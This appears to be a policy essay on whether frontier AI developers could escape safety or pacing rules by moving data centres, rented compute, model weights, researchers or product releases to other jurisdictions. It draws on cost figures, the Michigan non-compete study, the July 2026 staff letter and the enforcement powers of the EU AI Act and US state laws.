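Amazon equipped the Indiana site with chips of its own design, and a site with Nvidia chips costs more. Jensen Huang of Nvidia told investors in August 2025 that a gigawatt of data center capacity costs $50 billion to $60 billion, of which about $35 billion goes to Nvidia. Even a developer that could move its Nvidia equipment to a new site would therefore have to spend about $15 billion to $25 billion per gigawatt on everything else.

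Construction would take perhaps two years. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. At that pace, the record would grow about elevenfold during construction, so a copy of today's largest site would be far smaller than the largest when it opened. Until then, the developer would have to rent capacity abroad or keep training in the United States, under the rule it wanted to escape.

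Getting electricity could take even longer. Google has agreed to buy half the output of a Finnish nuclear plant, but only from 2030, according to BOL News' *Google to invest $15 billion in AI infrastructure in Finland*. The developer could get power sooner by choosing a place with a strong grid, as Google did for its new sites in northern Finland, though other companies want those places too.

Moving would cost the developer less than the full $32 billion, because it would end up with two data centres. It could rent the old one to another company, and should easily find a tenant at present, since Anthropic told investors that customers want more compute than it has. If no tenant appeared, and the old site lost its value evenly over five years, leaving it idle would cost about $6.4 billion a year.

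Contracts can make an existing site more expensive to abandon. Virginia will require data centres that sign grid contracts from January to commit for 14 years and put up collateral of as much as $1.5 million per megawatt, or $1.5 billion for a gigawatt, according to Rystad. Anthropic expects to spend at least $518 billion on infrastructure over a decade, and CNA reports that it must pay about 80 percent of this whether or not it uses the capacity. A company with such contracts can still build abroad, but it may have to pay for both sites. The relocation cost in the exit condition could therefore be several billion dollars for an existing site but very little for the company's next one.

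### Opposition to data centres at home

American developers took more interest in foreign sites in 2026, largely because building at home had become harder. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that voters favoured restrictions on data centres in 40 of 41 local contests on 3 November. Data Center Watch, a research group, counted 45 projects worth about $68 billion that were delayed or blocked between April and June as communities objected to their use of power, water and land, according to *Le géant de l'IA Anthropic reconnaît une perte nette colossale*. Oracle declared force majeure, a contract term for events beyond a company's control, on a New Mexico campus meant for OpenAI. Raimonde's *Anthropic IPO filing warns of power, water and climate-related risks* explains that environmental groups and regulatory setbacks had complicated the campus's power supply.

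Local moratoria (temporary bans) on new data centres have so far delayed few projects. The research firm SemiAnalysis tracked more than 400 local measures but found only three projects that moratoria were likely to delay, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. Those projects total about 2.3 gigawatts, compared with the 38 gigawatts that the firm expects to open in 2027. Most moratoria only freeze new applications, so they do not affect sites that already have permits. The moratorium in Brownsville, Texas, does not cover SpaceX's planned data centre because the city removed the land from its limits.

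The SemiAnalysis figure leaves out a pause on permits that Texas's environmental regulator imposed from September to 17 November. Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat who defeated Governor Greg Abbott in November, has promised a new pause from January. Estimates of the effect of such promises vary widely. Kazanov told Sunnucks that 26 percent of 633 gigawatts of planned capacity is in states whose new governor plans an immediate halt. That would be about 165 gigawatts. Rystad expects a Texas pause lasting until September 2027 to delay about 3 gigawatts, and over 10 if it lasts a year longer.

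Rystad's estimate is more useful because it accounts for how projects proceed in practice. Many announced sites are speculative, and about half the capacity planned for 2027 and 2028 is already under construction. Most of the delayed sites would still open by the end of 2030. Slow construction is a bigger problem, since it already pushes nearly a third of the capacity Rystad expects for 2027 and 2028 past its planned year. Most of the winning candidates had campaigned on making data centres pay their grid costs, which is different from stopping them.

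A 45 percent figure attributed to Goldman Sachs probably covers data centre delays from every cause, not just moratoria. Sunnucks writes that moratoria could delay as many as 45 percent of planned American data centres, and CoinGape's *Goldman Sachs Warns Democratic Wins Could Threaten 45% of US Data Center* has the same number in its headline. But CoinGape's article says that Goldman expects 50 to 60 percent of planned capacity to open on schedule, and it lists power prices, equipment shortages and a lack of workers among the obstacles. The 45 percent is probably the midpoint of the remainder. According to CNA's *Goldman sees US data center growth intact despite opposition*, Goldman said in early October that political opposition had a limited near-term effect and left its growth outlook through 2027 largely unchanged. Goldman said this before the elections, but most sites due by the end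 of 2027 would already have needed their permits.

### What Anthropic and Google are doing abroad

In the filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic lists as a business risk that most of its data centres are in the United States, which exposes it to regulatory changes, moratoria and power failures. The company said it was expanding abroad to reduce those risks, according to TNOnline's *Anthropic cita movimento contra centros de dados nos EUA como um problema*. It has signed letters of intent for foreign sites. Such letters are usually not binding, and a prospectus tends to list every risk the company's lawyers can identify, so the filing is better evidence that Anthropic intends to expand abroad than that it is doing so.

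On 9 September, Google announced that it would invest at least €13 billion ($15.1 billion) in Finland over two years, including at least three new data centres. On 4 November, it announced another $15 billion for Malaysia in 2027 and 2028, according to The Straits Times' *Google to invest US$15 billion in Malaysia in 2027 and 2028*. Together the plans come to about $15 billion a year. This is a small part of Google's expansion, since its parent company, Alphabet, expects to spend as much as $205 billion on capital projects in 2026.

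The midterms can hardly have caused the Malaysian announcement a day later, because Google must have been planning its expansion there well before the vote. It already had a campus in Malaysia, and on 2 November it had announced $160 million for a reservoir and water treatment plant there, according to Infobae's *Google invertirá USD 15.000 millones en Malasia para centros de datos* (2026).

Foreign governments also set conditions. Malaysia's prime minister said Google had accepted the conditions his government imposed. In October a Finnish regulator ordered Google to halt work at two sites until it completed environmental assessments, according to Fakti.bg's *Google to Invest $15 Billion in Malaysia*. A developer that leaves Texas to avoid a permit dispute may therefore face another one abroad.

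These plans are poor evidence that developers would move to avoid safety rules. The companies and analysts talk about electricity, water, permits and growing demand, and none of them cites an evaluator or a limit on training as a reason to move. If a town won't allow a data centre, the company has to build it somewhere else, but it can comply with a safety rule without moving anything. The plans do show that large companies can spread new compute over several countries within a few years when they have a reason to.

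Companies also have many places to move compute within the country. Kazanov expects them to try friendlier states, federal land and campuses with their own power before they go abroad. Bisnow reports figures from the property firm JLL showing that West Texas, Tennessee, Wisconsin and Ohio have gained most as construction spreads beyond the traditional centres. Companies could therefore avoid a state safety rule based on the location of data centres fairly easily, though a federal one would be much harder to escape.

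A site that a company builds abroad for its electricity could later become a refuge. The company can shift a training run to a working site without waiting years for construction, which makes relocation easier and may improve its outside option. The US government may try to prevent this. In late November Trump was looking to ban American companies from building AI data centres in foreign countries, according to *'We're going to keep it all in this country'* (Hale, 2026).

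### Renting foreign capacity

Renting compute can be faster than building it because the owner already has the permits and power, but it is still expensive at the frontier. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, reports that Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for capacity in two clusters and that either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. That is $15 billion a year, almost half the price of the one-gigawatt site in the example.

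Renting is quick only if the chips are available. Anthropic told investors it had wanted more capacity than its main cloud partners were willing to provide. It also agreed to lease about 401 megawatts in Kentucky for 20 years, but the owner will deliver that capacity in stages across 2027 and 2028, so the wait is about as long as for a new building. A developer looking for a large foreign cluster at short notice would have even fewer choices, because so much of the world's compute is in the United States.

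If Amazon or Microsoft owns the foreign data centre, an American law could also require that company to refuse certain training runs there. Even without a law, the owner could end the contract if it disapproved of the developer's conduct. If the contract allowed this on 90 days' notice, the developer could lose access in the middle of a long training run.

Chinese companies have used rented chips to get around restrictions that the US government takes very seriously. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most capable AI chips to China, and in 2023 it extended the restrictions to companies headquartered in China that take delivery elsewhere. The rules depend on where the chip goes and who buys it, so they generally did not stop a Malaysian data centre from buying chips and letting a Chinese company use them.

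In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal described one such arrangement. Four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives of data for training an AI model. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a data centre there. The engineers planned to train the model on those servers and take it home, so the company did not have to import any chips into China.

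This is the clearest case of developers using compute in another country despite a rule meant to keep it from them. But it was small by frontier standards. If each server held the usual eight chips, the company had about 2,400. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, has the equivalent of more than a million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Larger companies have since done the same. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models in South-East Asian data centres, and both companies are expanding in Malaysia.

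A pacing rule that limited training only in American data centres would have the same weakness. The United States could instead apply the rule to the customer, wherever the chips are. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access to chips under export controls, much like the block that Amodei later proposed. The equivalent for an American developer would be a limit on what it trains anywhere, including on rented machines. A training run over the limit would then break the rule even in Malaysia, but someone would have to detect it.

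### Copying weights

The engineers in Malaysia had a lot of trouble getting their data to the chips, but a finished model is much easier to move. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Copying it takes about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. A single server with eight large-memory chips can hold the model, though serving millions of people requires many more servers.

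Copying a model's weights abroad could get a developer around a limit on internal use, such as Amodei's proposed wait before a new model can help build the next one. If the wait applied only to computers in the United States, the developer could have the model write research code in a foreign data centre on the first day. Running enough copies to speed up research noticeably would require many rented chips, but far fewer permits than building a new data centre. Copying would not get around a limit on training a new frontier model, because training still requires a large cluster.

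Developers have their own reason not to copy a model to more sites, since each new site is another place where someone could steal the weights. A company as concerned about security as Anthropic would presumably hesitate to put its best model in a building it did not control.

Governments could control the export of weights directly. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but the Trump administration dropped it in May, before companies had to comply. Even with a licence requirement, officials would struggle to detect the transfer of a file that takes 13 minutes to send. But if the engineers who direct the model's work stay in California, an American court can still order them and their employer to stop.

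## Moving researchers

A court can stop engineers from running a model abroad only while it has power over them and their employer. Researchers can resign at short notice and take what they know to a company or country outside a safety agreement, but they can also resign to punish an employer that breaks one.

### What a researcher carries

A departing researcher leaves the weights, code and compute behind. They take knowledge that is mostly unwritten, such as which mixtures of training data worked, which promising ideas failed after weeks of expensive experiments, and how to rescue an unstable training run. Experienced researchers also have a feel for which experiment to try next, which they would struggle to write down.

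This knowledge saves a new employer time and compute, because the employer doesn't have to repeat the failures. But the knowledge goes out of date within a few model generations and is of limited use without a large cluster.

Confidentiality agreements forbid former employees from passing on secrets, but employers can rarely tell whether they comply. Marx and Fleming point out in *Non-compete Agreements* that it is easier to find out where someone works than whether they are misusing confidential information. Many companies therefore also use non-competes, which bar employees from working for a competitor, typically for a year or two after they leave.

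Trade-secret law works best against people who copy files. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential documents about the company's AI chips and data centres for the benefit of Chinese companies. The law is much harder to enforce against people who carry secrets in their memory. Some American courts accept the doctrine of "inevitable disclosure", which holds that an employee whose new job is similar enough to the old one cannot help using the former employer's secrets. California's courts reject it, and the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act does not let a judge block someone from taking a job merely because of what they know.

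### Moving to a rival that signed

Jacob Coxon worked at OpenAI from 2023 on making models more capable, moved to Anthropic in May 2026 and resigned four months later, according to 不懂经's *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026), a Chinese article based on a New York Magazine report. Moves from OpenAI to Anthropic are common. In 2025, the venture capital firm SignalFire estimated that OpenAI's engineers were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's were to leave for OpenAI. It also found that Anthropic kept 80 percent of its recruits for at least two years, compared with 67 percent at OpenAI.

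A researcher who moves between two companies that have signed the same agreement takes nothing outside it. The move can still weaken a promise that depends on a company's lead. Anthropic now promises to pause only if it is significantly ahead, so if a competitor caught up by hiring enough of its researchers, Anthropic would no longer be obliged to pause.

California law makes it easy for researchers to change employers. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code voids contracts that restrain anyone from a lawful profession, trade or business, with narrow exceptions. Employers cannot avoid the ban by choosing another state's law in the contract (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2008, *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment*). Developers also cannot agree not to hire each other's staff. Apple, Google and other technology companies had such agreements until the Justice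 Department sued them in 2010, and four of them later paid $415 million to settle a class action by employees.

Britain allows non-competes if they are no wider than reasonably necessary to protect a legitimate business interest. Employers can also put staff on "garden leave", paying them to stay at home during a notice period that may last several months. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had non-competes of six months for some of its British developers and a year for some senior researchers. A year away from frontier work would make much of what a researcher knows obsolete. The British government consulted in late 2025 on limiting or banning non-competes, so this difference from California may not last.

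### What happened in Michigan

The best evidence on how much non-competes keep people from changing jobs comes from Michigan, which lifted its ban on them by accident. The ban dated from 1905 and was among several old laws that the state repealed in March 1985 as part of an antitrust reform. Legislative analyses of the bill did not mention non-competes, and two lawyers active at the time told Marx, Strumsky and Fleming that nobody had meant to change the rule. So companies that wanted to keep their engineers did not cause the change, as they might have caused an ordinary reform.

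Marx and colleagues used patents to follow 98,468 inventors who, before Michigan's repeal, had patented there or in one of ten states that continued to restrict non-competes. They counted a change of employer when an inventor's next patent belonged to a different company, and found 27,478 such moves within states. They then compared the change in mobility in Michigan with the change in the other ten states, because a trend common to all eleven states could not explain a difference between them.

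This 2008 draft estimates that the repeal reduced the job-change rate of Michigan inventors outside the car industry by 19.8 percent relative to inventors in the other states. Marx and Fleming later put the relative fall among Michigan workers at 8.1 percent. Both estimates show a decline, but its size is uncertain. Non-competes restricted narrow specialists most, presumably because other firms that want them usually compete with their employer.

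Patent records omit people who do not patent and moves that happen between two patents. Michigan's engineers in the 1980s also had less money than AI researchers do, and a wealthy researcher can wait out a non-compete. Vic Gundotra, an executive leaving Microsoft for Google, waited out his by spending a year on philanthropy. On the other hand, frontier researchers are among the most specialised employees.

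Even on the larger estimate, non-competes seem a weak way to contain know-how. A developer that would otherwise lose ten researchers a year to competitors would still lose eight if non-competes reduced departures by 20 percent. Non-competes may also drive people away. Marx and Fleming report that inventors moved on balance from states that enforced non-competes to states that did not, and that the most productive inventors were especially likely to move.

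Non-competes can deter people without ever reaching a court. In 52 interviews with patent holders in speech recognition, a quarter of those who had signed one and then changed jobs also left the industry, though none of them had been sued. An employee who expects to spend two years outside the field will think harder about resigning over a broken safety promise. California's ban on non-competes makes it easier to resign in protest, but also to take know-how to a company that has made no safety promises.

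### Firms outside the agreement

Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021, and it released its first commercial model about two years later. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, left in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines in 2025 and hired many former colleagues. xAI began in 2023 with researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and elsewhere.

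A team of researchers who disliked a pacing agreement could thus start a company that never signed it. They would still have to pay for compute, which can cost over $1 billion a month to rent at frontier scale. Investors have backed such teams generously, but raising the money and then getting the chips takes time. A law that applied to every developer above a certain size would presumably cover the company by the time it reached the frontier, but a private agreement would not.

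The new companies also struggle to keep their founders. Two cofounders of Thinking Machines returned to OpenAI in January 2026, and two xAI cofounders quit within 24 hours of each other in February, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

Established companies that have not signed are a more immediate problem, because they can pay for researchers and may already have large clusters. Meta has offered bonuses of $100 million to recruit experts from other companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval*. For a company with spare chips, a few people who know how a competitor trains its models could be worth that much. Such offers would become more tempting if signatories paused and their researchers grew bored.

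Some people who leave still support restraint, however. Sutskever and several people at Thinking Machines signed the July 2026 letter on pacing, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*. Other former employees have set up independent auditors such as AVERI, which could help check whether developers comply with an agreement.

### Moving to another country

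A developer that wants to move research abroad needs people who are willing to go or already live there. Several American developers have research staff in London and Zurich, so they could expand those offices without asking anyone in California to relocate. A limit on training that applied only to work done in the United States would not cover those teams if they used chips located abroad.

Researchers already settled in the United States seem reluctant to leave. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace traced 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who had worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 still did. But Stanford HAI's AI Index for 2026 reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017. Neither figure isolates frontier developers or shows what researchers would do if a safety rule stopped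 their work.

Some researchers have gone the other way. Yao Shunyu left OpenAI and became chief AI scientist at Tencent, a Chinese technology company, in 2025. A few people like him could carry useful methods to a country outside an agreement, even if most of their colleagues stayed.

Immigration law affects how easily researchers can move or protest. A worker on an H-1B, the main American visa for skilled employees, generally has up to 60 days after leaving a job to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the country. A researcher on this visa who resigns on principle therefore risks more than an American colleague. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on many new H-1B petitions, which gives developers a reason to hire foreign researchers abroad instead.

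China restricts departures directly, requiring some AI founders, researchers and executives at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before travelling abroad, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Officials choose people by their individual importance as well as by rank or employer. The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) reported that by September the requirement had spread to some spouses and children. Both reports rely on anonymous sources, who could not say how many people the restrictions cover. Separate published rules, which took effect on 15 September, allow exit bans on people who endanger China's "industrial or technological security", according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

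Chinese officials worry about technology leaks, especially since Meta bought Manus, a start-up that had moved from China to Singapore. The reports don't connect the travel limits with safety. The limits do show that a government can stop researchers from leaving if it is willing to restrict their freedom severely, though engineers who want a foreign career may now leave before officials notice them. A democracy would find it very hard to justify similar treatment of people who had broken no law. It could more plausibly regulate their work, as the United States has done since 2022 by restricting how Americans may support advanced chipmaking in China.

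### Staff as enforcers

A firm that breaks a safety agreement gains less if some of its best researchers resign in response. In the earlier numerical example, a firm earned 5 in the period when it broke the agreement, compared with 3 for complying. If resignations reduce that 5 to 4, the lowest discount factor at which the firm complies falls from 0.5 to 0.33. If the firm can also move freely to a country where it could earn 2 per period, resignations lower the threshold from 0.67 to 0.5.

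Employees can sanction a developer by leaving, without going to court, and competition law is no obstacle if each decides independently. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin argues that pressure on developers has worked surprisingly well, partly because they fear losing people they need. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, about a dozen resigned, and Google did not renew the contract. But in 2025 Google removed its pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

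In November 2023, OpenAI employees used the threat to quit against outside restraint on the company. The board had dismissed Altman, and more than 700 of the roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless he was reinstated. He returned within days, and most of the board members who had removed him left. The threat was credible because Microsoft had offered the employees jobs and California law let them accept. Many also stood to make a lot of money from a planned share sale. Employees who have enough power to discipline their employer may use it to protect their pay or their chief executive.

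### The July letter

The July 2026 staff letter, "Pacing the Frontier", is the broadest evidence of what employees want. The signatories wanted the tools for pacing to be ready in case they were needed, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thezvi thinks this distinction allowed people with quite different views of the danger to sign. He reproduces a count from the first evening that divides the signatures by the number of employees listed on LinkedIn.

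| Company | Share of employees who signed | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |

The small percentages understate the signatories' importance, because the headcounts include many people who do not do research, and the signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. A number of Meta's other staff also signed, but thezvi noticed that xAI employees were conspicuously missing. That is a serious gap if staff are supposed to hold every developer to an agreement.

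However, the letter is weak evidence that staff would punish a breach, because nobody who signed it promised to resign or refuse work. Signing also put few people in conflict with their employers, since Amodei signed it and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Even so, some employees apparently saw a risk in signing, since 267 of the 1,134 entries on a copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) posted as *Pacing the Frontier* were anonymous.

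Employees of different companies can also help each other by showing where they stand. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic refused to drop limits on military uses of its models, and hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting such limits. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*, they argued that the government was trying to divide the companies by making each fear that another would give in, which would work only if nobody knew where the others stood. OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon anyway, though it said the deal included similar limits.

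### The resignations of 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards, resigned in February and wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week over its advertising plans. In October David Robinson, who says he led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, resigned and called the company's culture "broken". He argued that its habit of releasing products and then fixing what goes wrong guarantees periodic failures, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

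Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September attracted the most attention. According to NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?*, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly, and he left two months before his shares were due to vest. Giving up the shares made his warning harder to dismiss as a career move. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that two of Anthropic's team leads, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, then publicly confirmed some of what he had said while keeping their jobs. Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (making sure it does what people intend).

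*Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk after Coxon's post. Amodei published his proposal for pacing within days. The resignation may have encouraged him or affected his timing, but it cannot explain the whole effort, since OpenAI said it had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Nolan attributes the training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic partly to the concerns that produced the July letter, but the companies also had to investigate hacking incidents, so it is hard to tell how much staff pressure contributed.

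The companies had no binding joint agreement, so nobody resigned because a company had broken one. The resignations show that some researchers will give up money and status over safety, but not that enough of them would leave at the same time to delay a training run.

### Protection for people who report

Staff can also report a breach, which may do more than resigning because other companies find out sooner. Developers have sometimes made reporting expensive. Departing OpenAI employees once risked losing shares they had already earned if they didn't sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, refused to sign. OpenAI dropped the requirement after it became public.

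In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of the thirteen remained anonymous, according to The Hill. The group argued that without effective government oversight, employees were among the few people able to hold developers to account, and asked companies not to prohibit criticism about risks.

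California's SB 53 now gives some of this protection. It forbids developers from retaliating against employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents when those employees report a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people within the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. In the European Union, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

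These laws protect people who report illegal or very dangerous conduct, and breaking a private pacing agreement may be neither. If an engineer reports that a company has violated the framework it published under SB 53, the law applies because the violation is illegal. But if the engineer tells a competitor that the company secretly exceeded an agreed compute limit, the company could probably dismiss them for revealing confidential information. Bot Mutiny relays a report that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were justified without knowing what the researchers disclosed, but other employees may well become more cautious. A state-backed agreement could solve part of this problem by naming an official who may receive such reports and protecting anyone who makes them.

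### When the careful people leave

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman warned that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave when it declines, so an organization loses its most effective critics. At an AI developer, the employees most likely to resign over a breach of a safety agreement are also the most likely to have noticed it and objected.

OpenAI may have gone through something like this in 2024. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led its research on controlling future systems, resigned in the same week, and the company dissolved their team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", then joined Anthropic. More than two years later, the share of employees who signed the pacing letter was three times as high at Anthropic as at OpenAI. This difference is consistent with worried researchers having gathered at Anthropic, but it could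 also have arisen because Anthropic recruits such people directly and its chief executive had signed the letter.

This sorting is bad for an agreement that several companies must keep, because the developer most likely to cheat ends up with the fewest employees who would object, and the most careful one has more than it needs. Two weeks after Sharma left, Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause. There is no evidence that his departure caused the change, but he was no longer at the company to argue about it.

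Staying is not always effective either. According to 不懂经, some former employees in New York Magazine's report said managers listened seriously, promised changes and then did nothing. Someone in that position loses little influence by resigning and may gain some by speaking publicly. Hubinger and Marks suggest that employees can sometimes criticise their employer publicly while staying, at least at Anthropic. Such criticism probably works best when managers believe the critics could leave.

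That belief may weaken as AI takes over more of the research. The July signatories wrote that leading companies thought they could be close to automating it. A developer has less to fear from a resignation if its models can do most of the departing researcher's work, and fewer people would be able to notice a breach. Researchers who left would also take less know-how with them, since more of it would be in the model weights.

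## Moving releases

A developer decides who may use its model and where. It can block a country's users within minutes, so it can change a release much faster than it can move chips or people. The main cost is lost sales.

| Change | Rule it escapes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Launch elsewhere first | Sales rules in the delayed market, until the launch there | Weeks or months of sales in that market |
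| Withhold the model from one market | That market's sales rules | All sales of the model there |
| Serve customers from abroad | Rules based on a local office or local servers | Little, unless regulators block the service |
| Publish the weights | Rules that rely on restricting or recalling the model later | Much of the subscription income, since others can run the model too |
| Keep the model for internal use | Most sales rules | Whatever customers would have paid for it beyond the price of an older model |

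### What the European Commission can do

A developer that sells a general-purpose model in the European Union from California has the same duties under the AI Act as one in Paris. The European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Article 93*, it can require a provider to comply with the Act, to reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Act calls these demands "requests", but the Commission can fine a provider that refuses one.

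The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. A company also risks a fine if it gives misleading information or denies the Commission access to a model for evaluation. Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that refusing to answer a request for information is enough by itself to risk a fine.

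Suppose a developer has yearly sales of $40 billion, including $8 billion in the European Union. The largest fine would be $1.2 billion, far less than the sales it would lose by leaving. A fine alone is therefore unlikely to make the company leave Europe, though the company might decide that paying it was cheaper than complying. The calculation changes if the Commission restricts the model, because the company then loses its European sales anyway.

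In late August the Commission asked more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, about their safety and security measures. It was still reviewing the answers in October and had not announced any penalties, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an Arabic-language news report. The requests show that the Commission is willing to question companies based outside Europe, but it has not yet tried to collect a fine from one that has no money or staff in Europe.

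Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation*. A company could in principle have rushed a release before the August 2025 cutoff to gain those two years. The advantage would have been small for frontier companies, which replace their best models within months.

### The American state laws

The state laws apply on other grounds. California's SB 53 covers a developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heavier duties apply if the developer and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The operations count wherever the chips are, so a company in San Francisco cannot escape the law by training in Malaysia. Keeping the model off the market does not exempt the company either.

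New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 covers frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state. To avoid it, a developer would have to keep both its customers and its work on the model out of New York. Illinois will require annual independent audits of developers' compliance from 2028, according to Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. Connecticut's law is narrower and covers internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection.

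A state can sometimes regulate how companies in other states make a product by restricting its sale within the state. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from the offspring of tightly confined pigs, although farmers elsewhere produce almost all the pork that Californians eat. A state could argue by analogy that it may bar a model whose developer skipped a safety evaluation. AI companies would answer that AI, unlike pork, raises questions of national security, and the federal government might support them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says that the federal government has actively opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI.

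### When one market's rules spread

The political scientist David Vogel used the term "California effect" in 1995 for the spread of strict rules from one place to others. Sometimes other governments copy the rules. In 1994, twelve eastern states asked for federal permission to adopt California's car emission standards. Other times, companies follow the strict rule everywhere because making a second version of the product would cost more. That is why Americans in other states see California's cancer warnings on products.

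The legal scholar Anu Bradford described the European equivalent in her 2020 book *The Brussels Effect*. She gave five conditions under which companies are likely to apply one market's rules worldwide:

- **Market size.** Companies must lose a lot by leaving.
- **Regulatory capacity.** The government needs enough expertise and money to detect violations and punish them.
- **Stringent standards.** Lawmakers, usually with public support, must want strict rules.
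- **Inelastic targets.** Companies must be unable to avoid the rule by moving the thing it covers. Hazardous waste fails this test because a company can ship it to a country with weaker rules.
- **Non-divisibility.** Separate versions must cost more than following the strict rule everywhere, or be impossible. Two companies cannot merge in America and remain separate in Europe, so a European refusal stops the whole merger.

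In 2022, Josephson's *A California Effect For Artificial Intelligence* applied these conditions to three rules that California might adopt. He thought it about 80 percent likely that companies would apply a safety rule everywhere if it covered all models trained on Californians' personal data. A developer collects text from so much of the internet that it cannot pick out what Californians wrote. He gave the same probability for risk-based rules like those the EU was planning.

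A safety rule triggered by training compute got only 20 percent. Josephson saw little public desire to regulate large models. He also noted that a developer could save a copy of a model before it crossed the compute threshold, sell that copy in California, and keep training the version sold elsewhere.

These are one writer's early judgements. His political doubt looked too strong after California passed SB 53, which includes a compute threshold, in 2025. New York then changed the RAISE Act to bring it closer to California's law, an example of Vogel's first kind of spreading. The saved-copy trick does not work against SB 53, because a developer's duties under the law depend on what it has trained, not on which version it sells to Californians. But SB 53 mainly requires companies to publish and report information, so it is a weak test of whether a rule requiring particular safety features would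 spread.

How far a rule spreads probably depends on which part of the product it covers. Training a frontier model costs too much to do twice, so a developer subject to a European rule on training would probably follow it for every copy of the model. It could add a label or switch off a feature for European users at little cost, and would have no reason to do the same elsewhere. A pacing rule would spread in the same way as a rule on training if a large market made an evaluation before training a condition of sale. The developer could then avoid the rule only by staying out of that market.

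### Adapt, evade or withdraw

In Bradford's theory, a large market is a source of power over companies. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, adds that governments compete over AI and that companies exploit this. In a summary of the same research, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe the contest as a game with a fixed order of moves.

1. A government decides whether to regulate.
2. If it does, each company adapts its product to comply or tries to evade the rule.
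3. The government tolerates the evasion or enforces the rule harder, for example by extending it to conduct abroad that has effects at home.
4. A company that still finds the rule too costly withdraws from the market.

Suppose the developer with $8 billion of European sales makes $2 billion of profit a year on them and would spend $300 million to comply. If there is a 20 percent chance that the Commission will impose the maximum fine of $1.2 billion, evasion costs $240 million on average, slightly less than complying. If the Commission would also take the model off the market for a year, the average cost of evasion rises by $400 million to $640 million, and complying is cheaper. Withdrawal makes sense only if complying and evading would each cost more than the $2 billion of profit the company would give up.

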